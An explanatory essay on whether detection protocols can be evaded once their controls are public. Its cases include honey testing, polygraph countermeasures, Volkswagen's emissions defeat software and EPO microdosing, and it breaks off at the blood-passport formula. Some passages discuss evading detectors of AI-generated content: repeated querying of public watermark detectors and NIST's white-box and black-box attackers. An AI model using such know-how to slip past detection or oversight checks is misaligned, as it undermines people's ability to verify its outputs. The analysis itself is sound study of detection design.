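# Can a published detection test be evaded once its controls are known, and do independent signals help?

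## What a detection protocol is and what it means to know its controls

A detection protocol is a stated procedure that takes a measurement, compares it with controls and returns a verdict, such as that an athlete doped, an engine pollutes too much or a machine wrote an essay. One simple argument is that once a protocol's controls are public, anyone with something to hide can get a clean verdict from it. They would know what a clean result looks like, so they could alter whatever the protocol measures until their own result looked the same.

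The argument matters wherever people will trust a test only if they can read how it works. An athlete facing a ban wants to see how the laboratory reached its finding, and a carmaker needs to know what limit its engines must meet, but cheats can read the same details. If the argument holds without exception, whoever runs the test has to choose between letting outsiders check it and catching clever cheats.

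### The parts of a test

Suppose a food inspectorate wants to catch honey that producers have diluted with cheap sugar syrup. Its laboratory runs each jar through an instrument that gives a score from 0 to 100, and syrup tends to raise the score. The added syrup is the hidden property, and the score is the measured signal that stands in for it. With every batch, the laboratory also tests one jar that it knows to be pure and one to which its own staff have added syrup. Those two jars are controls, and so is the threshold of 60 that separates a pass from a flag. A control, in this broad sense, is any comparison condition, reference value, decoy or threshold that helps to tell a real signal from an artefact, which is a reading caused by the set-up and not by the honey. The decision rule is to flag every jar above 60 if both control jars score as they should, and to throw out the batch if either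 does not.

Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 jars, 100 stretched and 900 pure, and flags 80 of the stretched jars and 45 of the pure ones. The miss rate is the share of real cases that pass as clean, which is 20 in 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the test flags, which is 45 in 900, or 5%. With the threshold at 75, the laboratory might flag only 50 stretched jars and 9 pure ones, for a miss rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so reducing both requires a better measurement.

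The reliability of a flag also depends on how common the hidden property is. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of research on lie detectors, considers 10,000 hypothetical government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supported. A strict threshold that catches 8 of the spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees, about 200 for each spy caught. A lenient threshold that flags only 39 loyal employees misses 8 of the 10 spies, even if they know nothing about the test.

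A miss rate applies only to the population on which it was measured. An evader is someone who has the hidden property and wants a clean verdict. An informed evader also knows the protocol and adapts to it; machine learning papers call this an "adaptive attacker". A honey laboratory could report its 20% miss rate in good faith, having measured it on producers who had never considered the test, and still miss nearly every jar from producers who had studied it. The argument about published controls depends on the miss rate against informed evaders. The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection, but it limited that conclusion to examinees untrained in countermeasures. The evidence gave the reviewers no confidence that accuracy would hold up against informed evaders.

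### What a control does for the tester and for the evader

In an ordinary experiment, controls rule out artefacts. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from building biofilm, a protective layer. Some wells on the plate get no compound, so biofilm should grow there freely. Others get an antibiotic known to block it completely. If the untreated wells stay bare, a bare well elsewhere on the plate is not evidence that its compound works, because something else may be stopping the growth. An untreated control pointed to a possible artefact in a brain-stimulation study the paper also discusses. Some participants who received no intervention still showed a change in the accuracy of their responses, which was a reason to be careful about crediting the stimulation with any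 change in the other groups.

Detection protocols also use controls. *RedAct* (2026) describes a test for whether one AI model has learned from records of another system's work. The records contain a hidden mark that shows up when the tester queries the model with a matching key. The positive control is a model trained on marked records and queried with that key. The negative controls are an unmarked model queried with the same key, a marked model queried without the key, and a marked model queried with the wrong key. Each negative control rules out another explanation for a detection, such as the key setting off the detector by itself. The false alarm rate is the share of negative control runs in which the detector fires.

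A control covers only the artefacts that somebody thought of, and it may not catch all of those. *Negative controls*, which is about studies of exposures and outcomes, warns that a reassuring null result can come from two biases that cancel each other, and that negative controls may lack both sensitivity and specificity for the bias they are meant to detect.

Honey producers, unlike bacteria, can read a published protocol. Before publication, a producer knows only that the inspectorate tests for syrup. Afterwards, he knows that a blend passes if it scores like the reference jar, or at least below 60. The jar of pure honey defines "clean" for the laboratory, but it also gives the producer a target. Similarly, polygraph examiners compare a person's reactions to questions about the matter under investigation with reactions to comparison questions, so an examinee who can tell the two apart knows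 which reactions determine the verdict. The National Research Council noted that people can deliberately alter every physiological indicator the instrument records. Concluding that a producer can evade the honey test takes further premises, above all that he can lower the score without removing the syrup.

### Four meanings of "known"

People call a test "known" in at least four situations, and they differ a good deal in what they are worth to an evader.

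If the producer knows only the published method, he knows which feature of his honey the laboratory measures, but he has to guess how far to change it and will probably leave a margin. If the inspectorate has also published the exact controls and thresholds, he can drop most of that margin. If he can query the detector by submitting jars and seeing the verdicts, he can learn by trial and error even if he has read nothing, and he learns faster if the laboratory reports scores as well as passes and fails. If he has a full copy of the detector, with the same instrument and software, he can run as many trials as he likes without anyone keeping count.

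NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems along similar lines. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and may only be able to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST lists query access as a capability, separate from knowledge, which seems right because a producer can have either without the other. Analysts study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users. An evasion rate therefore means little unless we know how much knowledge and access the evader had.

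Watermarks, which are signals that a developer embeds in an AI system's output, illustrate the difference between reading about a detector and running it. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) calls a scheme public if everything needed for detection is publicly available, and private if only a privileged group can detect the mark. With a public detector, someone can keep generating new versions until one gets past it. A cap on the number of checks makes that harder, but nobody can impose a cap on software that people run on their own machines. Some schemes fall in between, with a public method that uses a secret random value, called a key.

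### Published is not fixed, and possible is not cheap

A fixed protocol keeps the same measurement, controls and decision rule while people or systems adapt to it. A published protocol can still change. The World Anti-Doping Agency publishes its *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025) and the technical documents that go with it. These documents cover, among other things, Decision Limits, the values above which a laboratory must report certain substances as an adverse finding. The standard first came into effect in November 2002, the agency amended it in nine different years up to 2021, and a further revision takes effect on 1 January 2027.

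The anti-doping protocol is deliberately kept fixed over shorter periods. When a new document lowers a limit, laboratories may not apply the lower figure to samples collected before the document's effective date, so an athlete can look up in advance the strictest limit that a sample given today will face. The World Anti-Doping Agency does not publish everything, though. It sends its Technical Notes, which give detailed guidance on particular methods, to laboratories in confidence. A protocol can also be secret but fixed, like a shop's fraud filter that nobody has updated for five years, and patient customers may still learn how it behaves. In the detection of AI-generated content, both sides change often. NIST describes a "constant cat-and-mouse game" in which generators improve and adversaries learn as soon as a new method appears. The argument for evasion is strongest where a protocol is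 both published and fixed.

A test that "can be evaded" may be easy or hard to evade. Evasion cost is what the evader gives up to obtain a clean verdict, whether in money, quality, performance or risk. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026) is unusual in recording it for each attempt to evade its detector, which searches program files for tables of numbers characteristic of certain new encryption methods. Three low-effort alterations failed: the score, out of 128, fell as low as 64 without crossing the detection threshold. A fourth brought the score down to 8 and defeated the detector, but it required substantive changes to the encryption code. The paper rates the effort for that alteration only as "moderate", without giving hours or money, so the result shows that evasion took effort but not how much. NIST says that removing watermarks also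 generally takes some effort or computing power, but that how far this would hold back malicious actors is an open question.

What evaders must give up to pass a test matters even when all of them pass. Suppose all the honey producers learn to stay below 60, and can do so only by adding a tenth of the syrup they wanted to add. The inspectorate's miss rate is then 100%, but buyers get nearly pure honey.

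Measuring a second signal can make evasion harder. For example, the inspectorate could keep its instrument and also check the records of sugar deliveries to each producer, which altering the honey does not change. A channel is one measured signal together with the detector that reads it, and a substrate is the physical or informational medium that carries the signal, such as text, isotopes in urine or electric current. Checking the delivery records adds an orthogonal-substrate channel, which is a channel on a different medium, chosen so that changing the first signal does not change the second. The second channel will help less if both can fail for the same reason, for example because one corrupt inspector handles both. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine the polygraph with other screening techniques, but found no serious investigations of such combinations.

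### Why testers publish at all

Keeping a test's controls secret might hinder evaders, but it would also make it harder for innocent people to challenge a verdict. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the doping case against the cyclist Floyd Landis, which cost him his 2006 Tour de France title. Berry (2008) then argued in *The science of doping* that the quantitative evidence in the case was uninformative, without taking a view on whether Landis had doped. Berry thought that cheaters were escaping while innocent athletes faced accusations. Nobody can make or answer an objection like Berry's without seeing how the laboratory reaches its conclusions. An athlete's lawyer also needs to be able to read the laboratory standard, because under the present rules compliance with it is sufficient to conclude that a laboratory performed its procedures properly. The same rules, however, bar third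 parties from demanding a laboratory's results in the World Anti-Doping Agency's quality-assessment scheme.

A second reason is that outsiders can check miss and false alarm rates only if they can repeat the procedure. An editorial that Nature published alongside *The Science of Doping* argued that accepting legal limits without rigorous verification produces an arbitrary test whose error rates "can never be known", and it blamed the anti-doping authorities for not opening their methods to wider scrutiny. The editorial was an opinion piece and is now old. The rules now provide for publishing technical documents and limits, but a limit can be published without its error rate. *Antidoping science* calls for laboratories to report data on the validity of each test and for regular updates on the likelihood of false positives.

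Publishing a protocol also helps laboratories coordinate. Two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same urine sample, and the World Anti-Doping Agency gives harmonisation as a main purpose of its standard. For watermarks, NIST points out that if only one company can run the detector, everyone else has to trust that company, and it may become a bottleneck. A public detector avoids both problems, but it also lets evaders practise on it.

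Secrecy can also keep researchers who want a test to work from finding its weaknesses. The National Research Council argued that no one can be confident a test will work against people trying to produce a false negative unless it has a well-supported theory, because spies may develop countermeasures that nobody has studied. It found the polygraph's theoretical rationale quite weak, and it recommended that research on detecting deception be openly reviewed and classified only for matters of identifiable national security.

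## The argument that a fixed and known protocol can be evaded

A honey producer who has read the inspectorate's protocol knows what score to aim for, but he still has to reach it with the syrup in the jar. The argument that he can do so, and that anyone could do the same with any test, has five premises:

1. The verdict depends on a signal, not on the hidden property itself.
2. The evader can change the signal while keeping the property.
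3. Knowing the protocol shows him which change is enough.
4. That change costs him less than detection would.
5. The protocol does not change before he takes the test.

If all five premises hold, the evader passes, so anyone who thinks a particular test is safe has to say which premise is false for that test. Showing that no test is safe is harder, because premises 2, 3 and 4 are factual claims about a signal and the people who might want to alter it, and they would have to be true of every test that anyone could design.

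### The formal version

Let *s*(*a*) be the score that the evader gets after taking action *a*, and let *t* be the threshold at which the laboratory flags a jar. Let *A* be the set of actions that preserve his goal, *c*(*a*) the cost of an action, and *B* the difference to him between a clean verdict and a flag. Evasion is possible when some action *a* in *A* satisfies both

*s*(*a*) < *t* and *c*(*a*) < *B*.

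Whether a producer can evade the test depends heavily on what goes into *A*. Cutting the syrup to a twentieth belongs in the set if he will settle for selling any syrup at all, but not if his goal is to sell honey that is one-third syrup. Two people can therefore agree on every laboratory result and still disagree about whether he can evade the test, because they have different goals in mind for him.

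The closest published model is in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). It has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that labels every possible input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees the rule and may change his input, at a cost that both players know. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to him, so he changes his input only if he can reach an accepted one at a cost below 2. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. Once it selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

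### A worked example

Real scores are noisy, so an evader can usually improve the chance of passing but not guarantee it. Suppose that scores for pure honey follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for diluted honey follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A laboratory that flags every jar scoring above 2 will flag 2.3% of pure jars and 84% of diluted ones.

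Now a producer finds a treatment that lowers the mean score of his diluted honey from 3 to 1. The laboratory flags only 16% of his jars, so the miss rate rises from 16% to 84%. The false alarm rate is still 2.3%, so an inspectorate that checks its instrument only against pure reference jars will not notice the increase in misses.

The obvious response is to move the threshold:

| Threshold | Pure jars flagged | Untreated diluted jars flagged | Treated diluted jars flagged |
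|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 98% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 50% | 2.3% |

The treatment has narrowed the gap between the producer's jars and pure honey from three standard deviations to one, and changing the threshold cannot widen it. The laboratory would have to flag half of all pure honey to catch treated jars as often as it used to catch untreated ones. If the producer could bring his mean down to 0, the test could not distinguish his jars from pure ones, because it would flag both equally often at every threshold.

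The flags also become less reliable. Among 900 pure jars and 100 untreated diluted ones, a threshold of 2 produces about 20 false alarms and 84 correct flags. If every diluted jar is treated, there are still about 20 false alarms but only 16 correct flags, so most of the flagged jars come from honest producers.

Suppose a clean verdict on a batch is worth €10,000 more to the producer than a flag. A treatment that raises his chance of a clean verdict from 16% to 84% is then worth about €6,800 to him. Lowering the mean further, from 1 to 0, would raise the chance from 84% to 98%, which is worth only about €1,400 more. He will not take this last step unless it costs less than that, so a sensible evader may stop at a mean of 1, where the batch still looks slightly suspicious.

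### Goodhart's law

A related argument in economics is Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The original version concerned monetary policy. Around 1970, research at the Bank of England, where Charles Goodhart worked, found a fairly stable relationship between the demand for money and variables such as interest rates, and the Bank used this work as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the relationship broke down within a couple of years for the Bank's main measure of money but held for a narrower one. Other developed countries had similar trouble between 1972 and 1974, and the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator almost always failed worst. Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in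 1975. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, reproduce the 1975 wording, in which an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when policymakers rely on it to control the economy.

Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to commercial banks, which the new regime encouraged to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. Nobody was trying to fool the Bank of England, so his law covers more than evasion. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional mechanism, choosing the highest scorers also selects for luck. In the extremal mechanism, pushing a measure to extreme values can take it into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal mechanism, a regulator's own intervention can break the link between measure and goal. The honey producer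 fits only the adversarial mechanism, in which an agent who has different goals and knows which measure the regulator uses can break that link.

The law is also weaker than its popular wording. Goodhart wrote that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, which leaves room for exceptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed. Where very large gaps are relatively common, pushing the measure up can harm the goal, which the paper calls the strong form of the law. In the weak form, further pushing is useless but not harmful. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't show by itself that every test fails once people know it, because that conclusion depends on the argument's other premises.

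### Signals that the evader cannot shed

An airline uses a scale to check whether a suitcase weighs more than 23 kilograms. The passenger knows the protocol perfectly but can't evade it, because the signal (the scale's reading) is so close to the property (the suitcase's weight) that he can lower the reading only by taking things out. Formally, every action that keeps the suitcase overweight leaves *s*(*a*) above *t*.

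Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, a study of how employers judge applicants, calls an attribute that a person cannot alter, such as age, an index, and one that a person can alter, such as education, a signal. (Spence took the distinction from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Elsewhere in this report, "signal" covers both.) Premise 2 does not hold if a tester can find an index of the hidden property.

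Such attributes are rarer than they look, because a detector relies on a measurement of the attribute, and the measurement can be wrong. The passenger can put the heaviest things in his coat. Nobody can change their age, but employers usually learn it from a document, which people can forge. Physical law fixes the mass of carbon dioxide produced by burning a litre of petrol completely, but it doesn't guarantee that all of the gas passes the sensor.

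A second gap is that something else might lower the score even if syrup always raises it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which a measure has several causes and the agent changes one that the regulator overlooked, perhaps because it had never varied before. A tester who wants to rely on a necessary consequence therefore has to show that the property always produces the signal, that the signal always reaches the detector, and that nothing the evader can do will cancel it. This is easy for a suitcase on a scale at a staffed desk, but it may be impossible for a complex chemical or statistical score, because it requires a complete list of causes.

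### Finding a change that is enough

Premise 3 looks weakest when the tester hides the controls or picks them at random. If the producer does not know the threshold, he cannot aim just below it. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless call secrecy "not a robust solution", since information about a rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. People also act without knowing the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that loan applicants will still try to improve their outcome when the lender withholds its rule, for example by opening or closing credit cards. It models the possible changes as a network, with links from each set of features to the sets a person can reach from it.

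Random controls do not require the method to be secret. Suppose the inspectorate draws a new threshold between 1 and 3 for each batch and reveals it only afterwards. The producer still knows that the threshold will never be below 1. To have at least an 84% chance of passing whatever the draw, he has to bring his mean down to 0 instead of 1. This makes evasion more expensive, but whether it stops him depends on whether he can reach 0 and how much that would cost. Choosing at random between quite different measurements would be a greater obstacle, because he would need one or more changes that together work on all of them.

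A producer who knows everything about the protocol but can't work out how to evade it can still search by trial and error. A score that depends on thousands of interacting quantities may have no obvious weak point, but he needs only one change that works. If one random variation in a hundred passes, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give him a 95% chance of finding at least one. To prevent this, passing variations must be so hard to find that no feasible search succeeds, as with guessing a long secret key.

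Computational difficulty can hinder a test's designer at least as much as someone trying to evade the test. Hardt and colleagues prove that when the costs of changing inputs can take any form, finding even an approximately optimal rule for Jury, the tester, is NP-hard. This means that no efficient method can do it in all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. By contrast, Hardt and colleagues simply assume that Contestant finds his best reply.

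### Paying for the change

The strongest objections concern cost, because there the literature has examples of tests that everyone knows and that still work.

Spence's own example has two groups of workers whom the employer cannot tell apart. Workers in one group produce 1 unit of value and those in the other produce 2. Acquiring *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, and education does not change what anyone produces. The employer announces a wage of 2 for everyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 for everyone else. Reaching 1.5 units would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and raise his wage by only 1, so he doesn't do it. A more productive worker does, because it costs him 0.75 for the same raise. The published rule therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though anyone could get the education. Any other threshold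 between 1 and 2 would also work.

The example works because the signal costs more for the people the employer wants to screen out. Spence argues that any alterable characteristic needs this difference in cost to stay informative. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the wage in the same way and the employer would learn nothing. With honey, a low score usually costs more to get when there is syrup in the jar, since the producer of pure honey gets it free. For the score to stay informative, that extra cost must also exceed what the diluter gains.

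Evading a detector can mean giving up what the evader wanted. A spammer could make a message look innocent by removing its malware link, but the message would then no longer serve its purpose. Hardt and colleagues built a rough estimate of such losses into a classifier and tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates were well off. The method has theoretical guarantees when costs are "separable", which includes cases where each state has a price regardless of how a person reached it. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of 50 books.

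Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out how far a tester can go by exploiting the cost of falsification. They study a public test whose inputs an agent can secretly falsify, with car emissions as their leading example. Suppose that faking an improvement costs a carmaker €1 million per unit of emissions and that approval is worth €20 million. The regulator sets the pass mark 20 units stricter than the level it actually cares about. A car dirtier than that level would need more than 20 units of fakery, which costs more than approval is worth, so its maker gives up. A car 5 units cleaner than that level needs 15 units of fakery, which costs €15 million, so its maker goes ahead. The test therefore passes all the acceptable cars and no others. Oddly, this solution requires makers of acceptable cars to cheat, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call productive falsification.

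The results get worse as faking gets cheaper. At intermediate costs, even the strictest available pass mark does not deter all makers of dirty cars from faking. The regulator does best by approving some dirty cars at random, so that their makers have less to gain from faking. At low costs, it also has to reject some clean cars. If faking is free, the test yields useful information only if the regulator can detect the faking.

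All this assumes that the regulator knows roughly what evasion costs, but evaders differ, particularly in scale. If the honey treatment costs €50,000 to develop and almost nothing to apply, someone who sells one batch would lose money on it. A producer who gains €6,800 a batch would recover the cost by the eighth. A test can therefore deter small producers but not a large one, or a specialist who sells the treatment to all of them.

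### When the tester revises the test

Premise 5 is false if the tester updates the protocol faster than evaders can adapt. It is also doubtful if the laboratory stores its samples, because an evader then has to beat the methods the laboratory may have ten years later. But if evaders learn of each revision before they take the test, the argument applies again to the revised protocol.

Frankel and Kartik examine where such a sequence ends. In their model, each person has a "natural action" η, which the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The decision-maker sees only the data *x* and sets an outcome *y* = β*x* + β₀, where β is the weight on the data. People respond by inflating *x* in proportion to that weight, so *x* = η + *m*βγ, where *m* is how easy the data are to manipulate. Giving the data more weight therefore makes them reflect gaming ability more.

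A naive decision-maker starts with a weight of β = 1, finds that people have begun to game the rule, re-estimates the weight from the new data, and repeats. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, the process settles at 0.7, where re-estimating from the data people produce under the rule gives the same weight again. The decision-maker would do better to commit to a weight of about 0.6. People game less at that weight, which improves the data enough to justify a weight of 0.75, but using 0.75 would bring the gaming back.

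The size of these effects depends on the parameters. If natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated, and *m* is such that revision settles at 0.7, then on a scale where ignoring the data gives a mean squared error of 1, the formula gives 0.87 for the naive rule, 0.30 for the settled rule and 0.27 for the best committed rule. In that case, gaming destroys most of the naive rule's value, revision recovers most of it, and commitment adds a little more. The information never becomes perfect, because the decision-maker cannot tell a high natural action from high gaming ability.

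These results also suggest that a fixed protocol need not be weak, since a tester who can promise not to react may deter manipulation that a more flexible tester would invite. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) finds something similar for an employer who keeps a worker on probation and chooses how to test him from moment to moment. A bad worker sees the choice of test and can pay to fake the evidence, so the employer has to limit how intensive the testing is to deter faking. An employer who can commit in advance keeps the test constant throughout, even when nearly certain whether the worker is good or bad. The reason to revise a protocol is that somebody has found an easy way around it, and revising it without that reason may do harm.

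### What is left of "any"

Mathematicians have settled whether evasion is always possible when a test is meant to catch forecasters who falsely claim to know the probabilities of a series of events, such as rain each day. The answer depends on the kind of test. A calibration test checks, for instance, that it rained on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass it on every possible sequence of days by randomizing the forecasts in a suitable way. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, report that such evasion is provably possible against every test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, provided that the test rarely rejects a forecaster who does know the probabilities.

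Olszewski and Sandroni then construct a test outside the class that requires the forecaster to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what he would have predicted had events gone differently. The test passes a true theory with probability one, yet every random device for producing theories is certain to fail it on some sequences of events, so the universal claim is false here. These sequences form a large set in a technical sense, but they may be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, for any finite list of processes that might generate the data, an ignorant forecaster can still make rejection unlikely under all of them.

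Spence's employer and Perez-Richet and Skreta's regulator are clearer counterexamples, since their tests are public and fixed and still sort people correctly. The argument still holds under three conditions: the protocol stays fixed, it measures something the evader can alter without giving up what he wants, and a clean verdict is worth more to him than the effort and expense of finding a sufficient alteration. Under those conditions, publishing the protocol will not stop him and will probably help him. How many tests meet them is an empirical question.

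Knowing any fixed protocol cannot lower an evader's chance of passing unless he makes a mistake, because he can always ignore what he has read and behave as he would have anyway. Publication may persuade some producers to stop diluting their honey. Among those who keep diluting it, the inspectorate should treat the 16% miss rate it measured on unsuspecting producers as a minimum.

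## Four ways round a known test

Evaders have beaten published tests in at least four ways. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. Trained examinees in polygraph experiments raised the baseline against which the examiner judged them. Endurance athletes took a blood-boosting hormone in doses too small to put them over a statistical limit. Chinese milk dealers added a chemical that laboratories counted as protein. The Volkswagen and milk frauds show how large evasion can become before anyone stops it. Experimenters have measured how often evasion works against the polygraph and the hormone test, but the results depend a good deal on the experimental setup.

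### Recognising the test: Volkswagen's diesels

Before selling a car model in the United States, a carmaker must show that the model's exhaust stays within legal limits. A technician drives the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a prescribed speed second by second, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The speeds, conditions and limits are all public. Volkswagen's diesels were allowed to emit at most 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

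The official emissions test puts every car through the same sequence so that the results are comparable. Hardly any real journey resembles that sequence, partly because drivers don't need to steer on rollers. In a notice of violation sent to Volkswagen in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained that the engine software monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. At other times it cut them back, so Volkswagen did not have to compromise on fuel economy, wear or performance. A more accurate laboratory instrument would have found nothing wrong, because the cars were clean during the test.

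The discovery came from road tests commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads and measured their exhaust with portable instruments. The engineers reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state regulator. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road too. It served as a control, since faulty instruments or unusually demanding roads should have affected all three cars.

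Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 cars to update their software. The California regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. Its engineers also altered the laboratory test slightly, repeating one phase of the standard sequence over and over, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the car kept running. The regulators would not approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and early in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did. According to the federal notice, which covered about 482,000 cars, emissions in normal driving were 10 to 40 times the permitted level. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

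Fines, buybacks and settlements have cost the company more than €30 billion, far more than it could have saved on emission controls. But evaders decide based on the costs they expect, and the software had worked in official tests since the 2009 models.

The European Union added an on-road test, which new models have had to pass since September 2017 and all new cars since September 2019. A technician fits portable instruments to the car and drives it in town, in the countryside and on motorways for 90 to 120 minutes. At first a diesel could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and the EU has since reduced that allowance in stages. Traffic, weather and route vary between trips, so there is no fixed sequence for software to detect. But the rules still define which temperatures, altitudes and driving styles count as a valid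 trip, so a manufacturer can read them to learn which conditions the test does not cover.

### Shifting the reference: the polygraph

The controls in a polygraph test about a crime are its comparison questions, which concern vaguer misdeeds that most people have on their conscience. Sensors record breathing, sweating and blood pressure. The examiner expects a guilty person to react more to the relevant questions, such as "Did you take the ring?", and an innocent person to react more to the comparison questions. In essence, the score is a difference:

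score = reaction to relevant questions − reaction to comparison questions.

A liar can lower the score by staying calm when the examiner mentions the ring, which is difficult, or by deliberately reacting more strongly to the comparison questions, which is easier. The stronger reaction raises the baseline against which the examiner judges the response to the ring.

Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, tested 120 people from the general community using the techniques of real investigations. Twenty were innocent of a mock crime and 100 were guilty. The researchers had taught 80 of the guilty subjects either a physical or a mental technique for producing a reaction during the comparison questions. About half of these 80 beat the test (with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way), and the mental technique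 worked as well as the physical ones. It was hard to tell who was using a technique, either by watching the subjects or by studying the recordings.

Changing the type of control does not remove the problem. The concealed knowledge test asks about details that only the culprit should recognise, such as which of several objects the thief took, and uses the wrong answers as controls. The verdict again depends on comparing responses to the right and wrong answers, and the examinee can influence both. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* reports a mock-crime experiment with 40 subjects in which a physical technique also lowered this test's accuracy, and a mental one lowered it less.

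Polygraph researchers reply that these experiments tell us little about ordinary suspects because the subjects were coached. Experts gave them instruction meant to resemble the training a hostile intelligence service might give its officers. People who improvise do much worse. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, reviewed 65 subjects from four mock-crime experiments and found that 60% of the guilty ones had tried to defeat the test on their own initiative. They mostly tried to relax or control their breathing, which did not help them. Those tactics target the examinee's reactions in general, whereas the trained subjects knew to work on the comparison questions.

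Reading about the test may not be enough either. In a 2007 experiment with 40 people, Honts and Alloway gave half of them a book that explains the polygraph and how to beat it. The book had no significant effect on the results. If that holds generally, publishing the protocol does less harm than the 1994 experiment suggests, and an evader needs to practice with someone who can tell him how he is doing, much as the honey producer learns from submitting jars.

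This reply is reasonable for burglary suspects but weak for security screening, where the National Research Council thought that effective countermeasures could seriously undermine the polygraph's value. A spy has a strong reason to train and an employer able to train him. Examiners have added sensors that pick up small movements, which helps against physical techniques but not against purely mental ones, which involve no movement.

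The experimenters knew who had beaten the test because they had chosen who would be guilty. Outside the laboratory, someone who beats the test looks like an honest person. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Investigators made progress when they compared his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official. Ames is not known to have used any trained technique, so his case shows only that the polygraph can miss a spy and that financial records can reveal one.

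### Staying under the threshold: EPO and the blood passport

Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Athletes inject a manufactured version so their blood carries more oxygen. Before laboratories could detect it, sports federations set upper limits on blood values. From 1997, for example, red cells could make up no more than 50% of a male cyclist's blood.

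Athletes appear to have adjusted to such limits. In cross-country skiing, the average concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, was 16.2 grams per decilitre in 1997–1999 and fell to 14.8 after the federation expanded its blood testing. It then slowly rose again while the share of young red cells fell, which suggested new ways of manipulating blood. *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011) describes this history and mentions a similar report from cycling.

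A direct urine test for EPO arrived in 2000. Manufactured EPO differs slightly from natural EPO in its electrical charge, and under an early rule, a sample was positive if more than 80% of its EPO was of the types typical of the drug. Ashenden, Varlet-Marie and colleagues (2006) gave two subjects nine very small injections of the drug over three weeks. Both kept a high haemoglobin concentration, yet within a day of an injection the test could no longer detect the drug. Laboratories have since adopted more sensitive criteria.

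The World Anti-Doping Agency introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009. The passport does not look for the drug. It follows an athlete's blood values over years and flags changes that would be very unlikely without doping. Before the first sample, the software expects the population average *m*, and after a result *x* it expects

(*m*/*B* + *x*/*W*) ÷ (1/*B* + 1/*W*),

where *B* is the variance between people and *W* the variance within one person. In a worked example from Ashenden and colleagues, *m* is 148 grams of haemoglobin per litre, *B* is 57.15 and *W* is 28.22, and a first reading may fall anywhere between 124 and 172. The athlete's first result is 134. The expected value drops to 138.6 and the permitted range becomes 121 to 156, so a reading of 160, which would have passed as a first result, would now count as abnormal.

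The software also calculates a score that combines haemoglobin with the share of young red cells:

OFF-score = haemoglobin (g/L) − 60 × √(young red cells, %).

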